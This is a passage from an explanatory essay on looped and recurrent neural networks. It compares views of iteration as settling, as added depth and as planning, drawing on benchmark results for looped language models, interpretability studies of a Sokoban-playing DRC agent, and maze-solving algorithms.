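Settling does not rule out search, since some searches, such as breadth-first search, also end at a fixed point. Another example is a simple method for colouring the nodes of a graph red or blue so that linked nodes differ. At each iteration, it tries changing each node, counts the clashes that would remain, and makes the best change. It leaves the colouring as it is once no change would reduce the number of clashes.

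If every node in the chain A–B–C starts red, there are two clashes. Changing A or C would leave one clash and changing B would leave none, so B turns blue. The next iteration changes nothing, so the colouring is a fixed point. Yet the method reached it by generating three alternatives, scoring them and keeping the best. The method is a simple form of *relaxation*, which repairs a complete but faulty answer step by step.

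Relaxation can also settle on a wrong answer. If the chain A–B–C–D is colored red, blue, blue, red, then B and C clash, and changing any one color still leaves a clash, even though red, blue, red, blue has none.

A network could do something similar without trying changes one at a time. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) notes that, under certain conditions, iterating toward a fixed point is equivalent to taking downhill steps on an *energy*, a function that gives every state a score. The rule 0.5*u* + 2 takes such steps on the energy (*u* − 4)². The rule 4 − *u* also moves in the downhill direction, on the energy (*u* − 2)², but each step is so large that it lands on the other side of the minimum with the same energy. If the energy measures broken constraints, moving downhill improves a candidate solution. But the direction of each step depends only on the slope at the current state, so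 the network may never represent a second candidate.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, call this kind of inference "adaptive search". They trained networks whose stable states are meant to be solved puzzles. A single run of 64 steps solved 93.0% of Sudoku-Extreme. They then ran each puzzle from 128 random starts and kept the run whose state was changing least at the end, which raised accuracy to 99.8%. If the network had been fully path independent and every run had settled, the restarts would have made no difference.

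The restarts amount to a search, since they generate alternatives, evaluate them and keep one. However, the researchers wrote the rule that compares the runs, so the result doesn't show that the network learned to search within a run. The rule is also reliable only if well-settled states tend to be correct. For a Tiny Recursive Model without the new training, a majority vote among the runs could do better.

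Settling by itself does not fully meet any of the four criteria for search. The first requires alternatives, but a state can approach a fixed point while representing only one candidate. The second requires an evaluation. An energy that falls at each step might look like one, but a researcher may be able to calculate an energy that the network doesn't represent. The third requires an experiment that alters the evaluation and checks whether the choice changes to match, and none of these studies of stability ran one. Settling comes closest to meeting the fourth, because extra iterations can improve the answer, but they may only bring the state nearer to one endpoint without extending or adding candidates. The graph-colouring method meets all four criteria and still settles, so evidence that could distinguish the two views has to come from the states before the network settles.

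## The view that repetition is a cheap way to add depth

Deeper networks usually perform better, and running a block of layers four times makes a network deeper. On the third view, this explains nearly all the benefit of looping. A looped network would then do roughly what an ordinary network of the same effective depth does, with fewer weights to store, and it would not need to have learned a repeatable procedure or a stable endpoint.

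Developers often describe looping as a way to add depth efficiently. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), the Chinese AI company Z.ai says looping gives "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count". After reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer drew attention, the machine-learning writer Raschka replied that looping just means reusing layers, and gave the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model that runs its 22 layers twice.

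### Looped and unlooped networks of equal depth

The early evidence comes mostly from image recognition. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared networks that repeat a block with networks that have separate weights for each copy of it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, looped and unlooped networks with 15 layers were almost equally accurate, though the looped network had 12 million weights and the unlooped one had 31 million. As depth increased, the accuracy of the simplest networks rose and fell in the same pattern with or without looping.

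Sharing weights lowered accuracy slightly on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. A standard 50-layer network scored 76.5%, and a version that shared weights between layers of matching shape scored 75.1%.

Looped and unlooped networks also performed alike on mazes when the test mazes were the same size as the training mazes. In a 9 × 9 maze, eight layers are enough to carry information across the whole picture, yet accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues spread out the filters so that each layer covered a larger area. With these filters, both kinds of network solved about 75% of the mazes at eight layers and 95% at 20. Extra depth therefore does more than carry information further, and on these mazes it worked equally well with shared weights.

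The natural comparison for a transformer with *k* layers looped *L* times is an ordinary transformer with *kL* layers. The looped network nearly matches the *kL*-layer one, and clearly beats *k* layers run once, on addition and on tasks that require following a chain of references through a sequence.

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on nested arithmetic, where the network had to give the value of an expression, modulo 23, without writing intermediate steps. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each training range.

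| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |

The results for 10 and 16 operations fit this view well, but at 24 operations the looped network did better than the view predicts. The 12-layer network could have matched the three-layer loop by learning the same three layers four times, so its low score comes from how it trained rather than from a limit on what it could represent. Perhaps sharing layers helps because a looped network needs to learn each arithmetic rule only once, while an ordinary network has to learn it again in every layer that uses it. All the networks had the same training budget, so longer training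 might close the gap.

Looping does not help models memorise facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small looped and unlooped models on invented biographies, with details such as name, birth date and university. Both kinds stored about two bits per parameter. By that measure, three layers run four times hold roughly a quarter as much as 12 separate layers, so looping is a parameter-saving substitute for extra layers only where those layers would have been computing something rather than storing facts.

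### Where accuracy levels off

If iterations work like extra layers, each one should add less than the last, as extra layers usually do. Huginn's scores follow this pattern. (Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests.)

| Test | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 49.1% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 43.5% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
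| MMLU (general knowledge) | 23.4% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 31.4% |
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

The point where accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example, it improved until about 20 iterations, and with 25 to 50 examples, until about 32. They suggest that the model uses the extra iterations to reason about the extra information.

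Curves like these overstate the value of looping, because a model trained to use many iterations works badly when cut to a few. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn that passes through the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy, while Huginn scored 53.6% with its full number of iterations and 34.0% with one. Huginn's own curve therefore shows a gain of almost 20 points, but it beat the twin by only about seven. On GSM8K, Huginn's lead was larger in relative terms, at 10.2% against the twin's 2.2%.

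The twin had as many parameters as Huginn but used far less computation, so the comparison does not show that looping uses computation efficiently. OLMo-7B, an ordinary open model, allows a rough comparison of efficiency. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. Huginn trained on 0.8 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.5 trillion, so multiplying parameters by tokens (32 × 0.8 against 7 × 2.5) suggests that Huginn used about one and a half times as much computation. It scored about the same on ARC-Easy, ten points lower on HellaSwag and far higher on GSM8K, though its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Looping let Huginn use half as many parameters as OLMo-7B, but there is little sign that it saved computation.

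Ouro levels off much sooner. It finished its training with four iterations, and most of its scores peak between three and five.

| Model and test | 1 iteration | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller base model, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Larger base model, HellaSwag | 68.9% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| Smaller reasoning model, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
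| Larger reasoning model, AIME 2025 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 24.3% |

The reasoning models write long solutions to the competition problems in OlympiadBench and AIME, which may explain why their scores on these benchmarks fall so steeply at both ends. If each token has a 0.01% chance of containing an error that ruins the solution, a 10,000-token solution has about a 37% chance of avoiding such errors. Doubling the error rate per token lowers that chance to 14%, but the same change would hardly affect scores on a multiple-choice test.

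Ouro's results also fit the pattern that repetition helps more with computing than with memorising. With four iterations, its smaller base model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, beat Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with four billion, by 82.4% to 59.6% on MATH500, but lost on MMLU, 67.4% to 73.2%. Different training data could account for some of this. Repetition again saves memory but not computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more computation than one pass through four billion.

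### Looping only once

The full title of *LoopCoder-v2* includes the advice "Only Loop Once", meaning one extra pass, or two in total. Yang and colleagues trained four seven-billion-parameter coding models from scratch, one each with one, two, three and four passes, on the same 18 trillion tokens. They tested each model with the number of passes it had trained with, so the three- and four-pass models were not running more passes than they had trained for.

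Their average scores on ten coding and tool-use benchmarks were 38.0% with one pass, 46.5% with two, 36.9% with three and 34.3% with four. But on Mind2Web, a test of navigating websites, the four-pass model did best, scoring 41.4% against the two-pass model's 34.5%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the misalignment caused by overlapping the iterations. They measured the harm from misalignment by the distance between neighbouring tokens' states, and the benefit of each pass by how much it changed the model's predictions. They report that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but that ratio means little because the two quantities have different units.

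The second pass also left the tokens' states more varied than any later pass did, and the third partly reversed the second's changes. All three looped models have the misalignment, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary looping would also have peaked at two passes. Parcae's best results came at about eight iterations and Huginn's at 16 or more, so "only loop once" probably applies to this design and not to looping in general.

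Diminishing returns seem to be general. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate by Schwethelm and others that looping a block *r* times is worth only *r*^0.46 times its unique parameters, judged by how well the model predicts text. By this estimate, two passes are worth about 1.4 times the parameters, four about 1.9 and eight about 2.6, while the computation grows in proportion to the number of passes. If this is right, looping layers helps much less than adding the same number of new ones.

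### GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini

Two commercial models released in November 2026 loop their middle layers a small, fixed number of times. The larger is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's first 26 layers run once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once. This gives an effective depth of 26 + 56 + 24 = 106 from 78 stored layers.

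Z.ai converted an existing model by training it further, because looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones on the same training budget. When the second pass overwrote the state, the state's values grew too large for the later layers, so Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of the update to keep for each token and each pass. After training, the first pass made small changes and the second applied its full update, so the two passes had different roles despite sharing weights.

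The only controlled test that Z.ai has published used a model with 30 billion parameters. Maier gives the scores with and without the loop.

| Test | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 19.17% | 30.42% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58% | 56.26% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33% | 47.67% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 71.65% | 75.05% |
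| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20% | 53.47% |

The largest gain is on mathematics, as the results from Huginn and Ouro would suggest, but AIME has only 30 questions and the gain is between three and four questions. The looped model had the same number of parameters but used about 10% more training computation. Z.ai did not compare it with an unlooped model of the same effective depth, so the test shows that the loop helped, but not that it was as good as extra layers.

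Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 performs like a model with two to three trillion parameters, but has published no benchmark scores for it. By the *r*^0.46 estimate, running 28 of its 78 layers twice is worth about 10.5 extra layers if all layers are the same size, which would make GLM-5.4 equivalent to a model of roughly 850 billion parameters. That estimate is for text prediction, and looping may help more with reasoning, but the gap between the two figures is very large.

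Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines, its developer, reports in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) that it resolves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, more than any other open model with under 100 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of the model's 24 layers run three times, for an effective depth of 48 layers (12 + 36). The model stores 26 billion parameters and activates about 3.1 billion of them for each token, or 5.4 billion if the repeated passes count separately.

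Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) says the loop makes the model "work like it had more parameters". The biography experiment suggests this is true for reasoning but not for storing facts.

Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8 27B on a broad index of intelligence tests with about a third of the computation. It is unclear how much of that saving comes from the loop, because Inkling also saves computation by using only a small part of its weights for each token.

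### More passes, more parameters or more text

A developer could use the same computation for a larger model or a longer chain of thought. Whether another iteration is the best use of that computation depends on which resource is scarce.

If memory is plentiful, a larger model looks better for general text prediction. Running every layer four times takes about as much computation per token as quadrupling the parameters, but by the *r*^0.46 estimate it helps less than doubling them would. Looping makes more sense on a laptop, where memory is the limit, or on tasks that need many steps and few facts.

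Extra iterations might also offset their added computation by shortening the text. Thinking Machines says that looping lets Inkling reach the right answer with fewer tokens, yet Artificial Analysis found that Inkling wrote about 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score. Both can be true, since the two models differ in many ways besides the loop. In Z.ai's cleaner comparison, the looped model wrote between 2% and about 15% less. However, if its layers have the same proportions as GLM-5.4's, the loop adds 36% more layer passes per token. Even with 15% fewer tokens, an answer would then take about 1.36 × 0.85 = 1.16 times as much computation, so the case for the loop depends on its higher scores.

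Written reasoning can bring much larger gains than a second pass. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the second pass raised the *LoopCoder-v2* score from 27.4% to 35.4%. Training the two-pass model to write out its reasoning raised the score to 62.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that looping and written reasoning complement each other. But they do not compare the two using equal amounts of computation, and a long chain of thought can take many times as much as a second pass.

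### Equal scores and equal computation

A looped network and a deeper ordinary network may compute their answers differently even if they score the same. The looped network could repeat a single procedure while the ordinary one runs a series of different procedures.

Schwarzschild and colleagues anticipated this objection. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to name the object in a photograph from their image classifiers' internal state after each of four blocks. The probes scored 82%, 87%, 90% and 91% on the unlooped network and 82%, 88%, 89% and 90% on the looped one. In the looped network, the same filters responded to edges and textures in early iterations and to more complex patterns in later ones, much like the separate layers of an ordinary network.

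This is decent evidence that looping imitates depth in image recognition, but weaker evidence about how the two networks reach their answers, because a probe shows only that information about the object is present. In a direct comparison of features, an eight-layer network had a similarity of 0.843 with its looped counterpart and 0.819 with an unlooped network half as deep, which is a small difference. These comparisons also used photographs rather than mazes, where a repeated procedure would be more useful.

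A recurrent network and an ordinary network that give the same outputs at the trained depth may still behave differently beyond it. The ordinary network has no further layers to run, while the maze networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* solved more of the larger mazes with extra iterations. The view that repetition is only a substitute for more layers does not explain that gain. GLM-5.4 and Inkling cannot be used to test this view because they always run two and three passes respectively, which gives no information about extrapolation.

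Thinking Machines also released a version of Inkling with a variable number of loops. *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that this version's score on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice the number used in training. This suggests that at least one language model has learned a step that remains useful beyond its trained depth. A scalable algorithm or a state that settles slowly could produce this result.

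A more direct test of the view could give each iteration of a trained looped network its own copy of the weights and continue training. If sharing had merely compressed several different layers into one, the copies should diverge and accuracy should rise, whereas the copies should change little if the network repeats one procedure. The test would need a task with no facts to memorise, such as the nested arithmetic, because the extra weights would otherwise raise accuracy just by storing more facts.

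## The view that repetition can become planning: the Sokoban agents

The fourth view is that extra iterations can become planning when training rewards foresight. The network needs only repeated computation and a task in which careless moves have serious consequences. It doesn't need a planning module or the rules of the game. Most of the evidence comes from one small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

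### A game that punishes haste

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. A push that looks like progress can also block another box and make the level unsolvable several moves before the problem is visible.

Such mistakes greatly lower the score. In the standard training setup, an agent loses 0.1 points per move, gains 1 for each box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. With four boxes, a 30-move solution scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that quickly places three boxes but traps the fourth gets 3 points for the boxes and loses 12 by the 120-move limit, for a total of −9.

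### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues designed the network that most of this research uses, the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in its state and what it replaces. A ConvLSTM arranges that state as a grid, with a set of numbers for each square of the board, and updates it with convolutions.

The main version stacks three ConvLSTM layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and runs the stack for three iterations before every move, so each move involves nine layers of sequential computation. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, and every layer receives the current board at every iteration. The latent state also carries over from one move to the next, so by the tenth move it has passed through 90 layers.

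This design has no built-in component for predicting the next board or comparing moves. Training is *model-free*, meaning that the weights are adjusted toward higher scores by trial and error, without a simulator for the network to use. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for two billion moves. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. An image-processing network without recurrence and with more than twice as many weights solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

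### What thinking time buys

A researcher can give the DRC more time by showing it the opening board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it outputs. Each of these *thinking steps* adds three iterations.

Extra thinking steps are usually reported to raise the solve rate by 4.7%, but it is unclear how many steps this takes. Taufeeque and colleagues reported the figure for six steps in 2024, with performance dropping slightly beyond 16. Their 2025 study gives the same figure for a network that receives the first board ten times. If the figure means percentage points on medium levels, the network goes from solving about 77% of them to about 81%, a real but modest gain.

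Extra thinking time helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions. It also helped where an early push makes the level unsolvable. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it ran without them. In one such level, it nudged one box aside and then blocked a second box while pushing a third. With the thinking steps, it pushed the third box first and left room for the others.

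However, the thinking time the network needed for a level was only weakly related to the amount of work needed to solve it with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. This counts against the network running something like A\*, though different levels could be hard for a search that uses different rules of thumb.

### Reading a plan out of the latent state

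A better solve rate doesn't show what happened during the extra iterations, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the latent state of a DRC they had trained. They labelled each square of the board with the direction in which a box would next leave it, or "never" if no box would. A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Both sets depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they can't be filled in until the level is over.

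They then trained probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers at a single square. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to compute a solution itself, and it did far better than a similar probe that was given the board instead of the latent state. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that mostly run from boxes to targets.

When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra iterations, the map's arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer, workable one then replaced it. In others, the agent changed which box it would push to which target.

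Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map in their network in 2024, and it predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 moves ahead. But they also found one in the network without recurrence, where the probe was almost as accurate. That map formed over the early and middle layers, and it didn't improve between moves because the network recomputed everything at each move. So a network can form a plan through ordinary depth, without repetition. Recurrence lets the DRC keep working on a plan it has already started.

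### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They then added patterns to the latent state: the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

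| Layer edited | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. This is good evidence that the arrows guide behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network compares routes, because the edit had already ruled out the short one.

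The edits worked less reliably on ordinary hard levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited a box's next direction, they succeeded 49% of the time. The edits tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. The plan for the boxes evidently takes priority, and the agent's walking route mostly follows from it.

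Bush and colleagues also tracked the arrows over the first 50 million moves of training. Versions of the network with more accurate arrows gained more from thinking time. This would be expected if the arrows are the plan, but many abilities improve together during training, so the edits are stronger evidence.

### Pacing before a push

The DRC sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, though each move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves, and proposed that the agent circles to gain time to plan.

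Several experiments support this. On hard levels, the arrows had an accuracy score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. They then improved 60% faster per move during the cycle, though some of that difference may arise because a worse plan has more room to improve. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 moves in 60% of levels.

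The researchers also trained new versions of the network that could stand still. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same.

Pacing works like a halting rule, though nobody designed it as one. By the scoring above, six wasted moves lose 0.6 points, while solving a level scores about 20 points more than ruining it. Pacing therefore makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of success by three percentage points, ignoring the lower weight that training gives to later rewards. Yet a probe could barely detect from the latent state whether the agent was in a cycle, so pacing doesn't seem to depend on any clear internal signal for it.

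### How the network draws a route

These findings are all compatible with search, but Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they also fit a network that repeatedly improves one plan using rules of thumb. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights to try to settle the question.

Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers, called *channels*, at every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, which hold future moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. The plan can be read directly from these values, without a probe.

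The network builds the plan with *kernels*, the small patterns of weights that a convolution applies at every square. The process has five parts:

1. **Starting:** kernels that read the board switch on a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extending:** other kernels lengthen each route by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
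3. **Stopping:** walls and targets add negative values, which keep the route from running through or past them.
4. **Backtracking:** the extending kernels also carry negative values back along a blocked route. This erases its last few squares and lets another route grow.
5. **Competing:** where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

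Suppose the target lies below and to the right of a box, with nothing in the way. Pushing the box down then right is as good as pushing it right then down, and both routes appear in the path channels before the agent's first move. In the level the researchers built to test this, the connections that reinforce "down" were slightly stronger than those for "right", and the agent had settled on the down-first route by the second move.

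Competition would cause trouble if two boxes had to cross the same square at different times, since the earlier push would erase the later one. The network avoids this by using short-term channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and long-term channels for later moves. Only the short-term channels compete. Once the first box has moved, the plan for the second passes from the long-term channels to the short-term ones.

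To act on the plan, the network shifts each box's route back one square to find where the agent has to stand. Other channels then pick out the arrow at the agent's current position and pass it to the readout.

### Testing the mechanism

The researchers first checked whether the path channels hold the plan. They erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, leaving the network to rebuild it from the current board, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing only 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

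Editing the path channels changed the agent's next move in 88% of cases. Edits to the channels that hold only the upcoming move worked about 99% of the time, but those channels sit just before the output, so that result is weak evidence of planning.

Other experiments tested the individual parts. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, the network kept both routes in the example active instead of choosing one. To test backtracking, they used a 20 × 20 level where the route from the target runs into a wall. Normally, negative values travel back from the wall to an earlier junction, and the route takes the other branch. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network continued its route into the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit prevented a route from being erased 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the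 time in short-term ones, where other processes also use negative values.

The same team found path channels and extending kernels in four more networks that it trained from different random starts, and the competition pattern in most of them. In the main network, that pattern was in place after 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training.

The mechanism also explains why the network failed on some larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the readout so that the network could play on larger boards, and tested it on levels with one long zigzag corridor. It solved these levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on all larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. The 2025 study found that on large boards, the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. This repair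 is strong evidence that the researchers understand the mechanism, but it also shows that training had found a step suited to small boards, and that more iterations alone could not overcome this limit.

### Does the agent search?

The DRC meets the first of the four criteria for search, which requires alternatives. Its path channels show two routes for one box developing at the same time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans replace one another but found no sign of two plans at once.

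It is harder to judge whether the network evaluates routes. Negative values mark a route as impossible, and a route's strength decides whether it survives, but strength does not measure how many moves the route takes. The 2025 study tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. Normally every route starts from nothing, so the first to connect is usually the shortest.

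This evaluation is crude but tracks something useful. It differs from the training objective, which penalizes every move. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a small, concrete example of the gap between training objective and mesa-objective that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

The causal criterion is the best supported. Changing the values at a wall keeps a bad route from being discarded, removing the competition between routes leaves none selected, and giving one route a head start changes which is selected. More iterations also extend the routes, as the fourth criterion requires, at least until the signal fades.

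So the agent meets all four criteria when it looks for a route for a single box. It is less clear whether it searches over complete solutions. Sokoban is hard mainly because the boxes get in each other's way, and the 2025 study doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Thinking time helps most on levels that include those where a hasty first push blocks the rest, so the search for single-box routes, which is the best-understood part of the mechanism, may not account for the whole benefit. On some simple levels, the agent also tries forever to put two boxes on the same target, which comparing complete solutions ought to prevent.

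This distinction removes most of the conflict between the two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues. In 2024 they looked for a value attached to each whole plan. They could read the network's estimate of its future score from the latent state almost perfectly, but the estimate looked more like a count of the squares the agent would step on than a comparison between plans. In 2025 they found a comparison between pieces of a route rather than whole plans.

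### Planning as settling in the brain

The DRC builds many parts of a route at once, and these compete until one pattern remains. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose that this brain region plans in much the same way. They build on recordings from mice and monkeys carrying out a memorised sequence of actions. Different groups of neurons represented different steps of the sequence at the same time.

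In their model, the *spacetime attractor*, each neuron stands for a place and a delay, such as "at this square three moves from now". Neurons excite each other if one move leads from the first place to the second, and neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other. The connections therefore contain a map of the possible moves. One input marks where the animal is now, and others mark which places will be rewarding and when. Activity starts diffuse and settles into a fixed point that represents a whole path. After each move, the pattern shifts forward by one step.

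Jensen and colleagues contrast this with sequential search, which simulates possible futures one after another. But their model still chooses between paths as it settles. When two separate paths led to the goal, both appeared at first, and then the model settled on one, though not always the same one. When one path was shorter, the model reliably chose it, unless its initial activity was close to the longer path. A head start has a very similar effect in the DRC. Recurrent networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on tasks with changing rewards learned a similar solution without having it built in.

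The journal *eLife* published two reviewers' comments on the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer doubted that the network is an attractor, because the simulations covered few time steps, and the other asked whether a path would persist without constant input. The published version states that the fixed points depend on continuing input and that, when the reward input stops, the planned path becomes a diffuse spread around the current location.

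Both reviewers also asked where the reward inputs come from. If something else has already worked out which places will be rewarding and when, much of the planning may be done before the network starts. Jensen and colleagues assume that the rewards are known. One reviewer added that the test problems were short and had few branches, and that the work describes a mechanism more than a new theory of planning. This reviewer also wondered whether any network trained on tasks of a fixed length would develop a similar code for future time.

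The question about reward inputs applies less to the DRC, whose input is a picture of the board with the targets marked. The picture doesn't show which squares will matter at which moment, so the network has to work that out during its iterations.

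## Do networks that solve larger mazes know how to solve mazes?

Mazes are a simpler test than Sokoban because people already know several ways to solve them, and different methods fail on different mazes. A network's mistakes can help identify its method. Deep thinking networks might solve larger mazes by searching, or by a simpler procedure that scales without search.

Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced their networks by comparing them to a person who solves large mazes with "the very same search techniques" that worked on small ones. At least one such network seems to solve mazes without searching.

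### Filling in dead ends

*Dead-end filling* closes every open cell that has exactly one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until no such cell is left. In the maze below, # is a wall, a dot is an open cell, S is the start, G is the goal and x is a cell the method has closed.

```
Start       2 rounds    6 rounds
#######     #######     #######
#S....#     #S..xx#     #S..xx#
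###.###     ###.###     ###.###
#.#...#     #x#...#     #x#...#
#.#.#.#     #x#.#.#     #x#x#.#
#...#G#     #...#G#     #xxx#G#
#######     #######     #######
```

The first round closes the tip of each branch, which turns the next cell along into a dead end. The upper branch is gone after two rounds and the lower one after six. Every remaining cell between S and G then has two open neighbours, so the method stops with only the route open.

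Dead-end filling works on a loop-free maze of any size because every branch off the route ends in a dead end. Larger mazes have longer branches and need more rounds. Updating a cell requires information only from its immediate neighbours, which suits a convolutional network. Dead-end filling is therefore a scalable algorithm in Bansal and colleagues' sense.

But dead-end filling is not search by the four criteria. It never compares routes, and it closes a cell for having only one open neighbour, wherever the goal is. Closing a cell does reject every route through it, but calling this search by elimination stretches the word a long way, since the goal affects the process only by being exempt from closure.

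Removing one wall is enough to make it fail:

```
Start       2 rounds    1,000 rounds
#######     #######     #######
#S....#     #S..xx#     #S..xx#
###.###     ###.###     ###.###
#.....#     #.....#     #.....#
#.#.#.#     #.#.#.#     #.#.#.#
#...#G#     #...#G#     #...#G#
#######     #######     #######
```

The lower branch now forms a loop. Every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling leaves seven cells that lead nowhere in the answer, however long it runs. If a loop offers two routes to the goal, dead-end filling leaves both. Breadth-first search handles either case because its notes lead back along a single route.

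The two methods always give the same answer on loop-free mazes but take different steps. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) relies on this to build its training data. It writes out the steps for solving each of 7.2 million loop-free mazes under several strategies, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and dead-end filling.

### Larger mazes, different starts and loops

The original networks were trained on mazes without loops. In the thesis *Deep Thinking Systems*, Schwarzschild (2023) explains that a program builds each maze from a spanning tree, which joins all the cells with exactly one route between any two. Schwarzschild also writes that the program picks the start and goal at random, but according to Knutson and colleagues, the start in these mazes always has exactly one open neighbour.

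Knutson and colleagues tested two published networks trained only on 9 × 9 mazes of this kind. DT-Net, from Bansal and colleagues, uses recall and was trained with the progressive loss. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, is an equilibrium network trained to be path independent. An output counted as correct only if it was a valid route of the shortest possible length.

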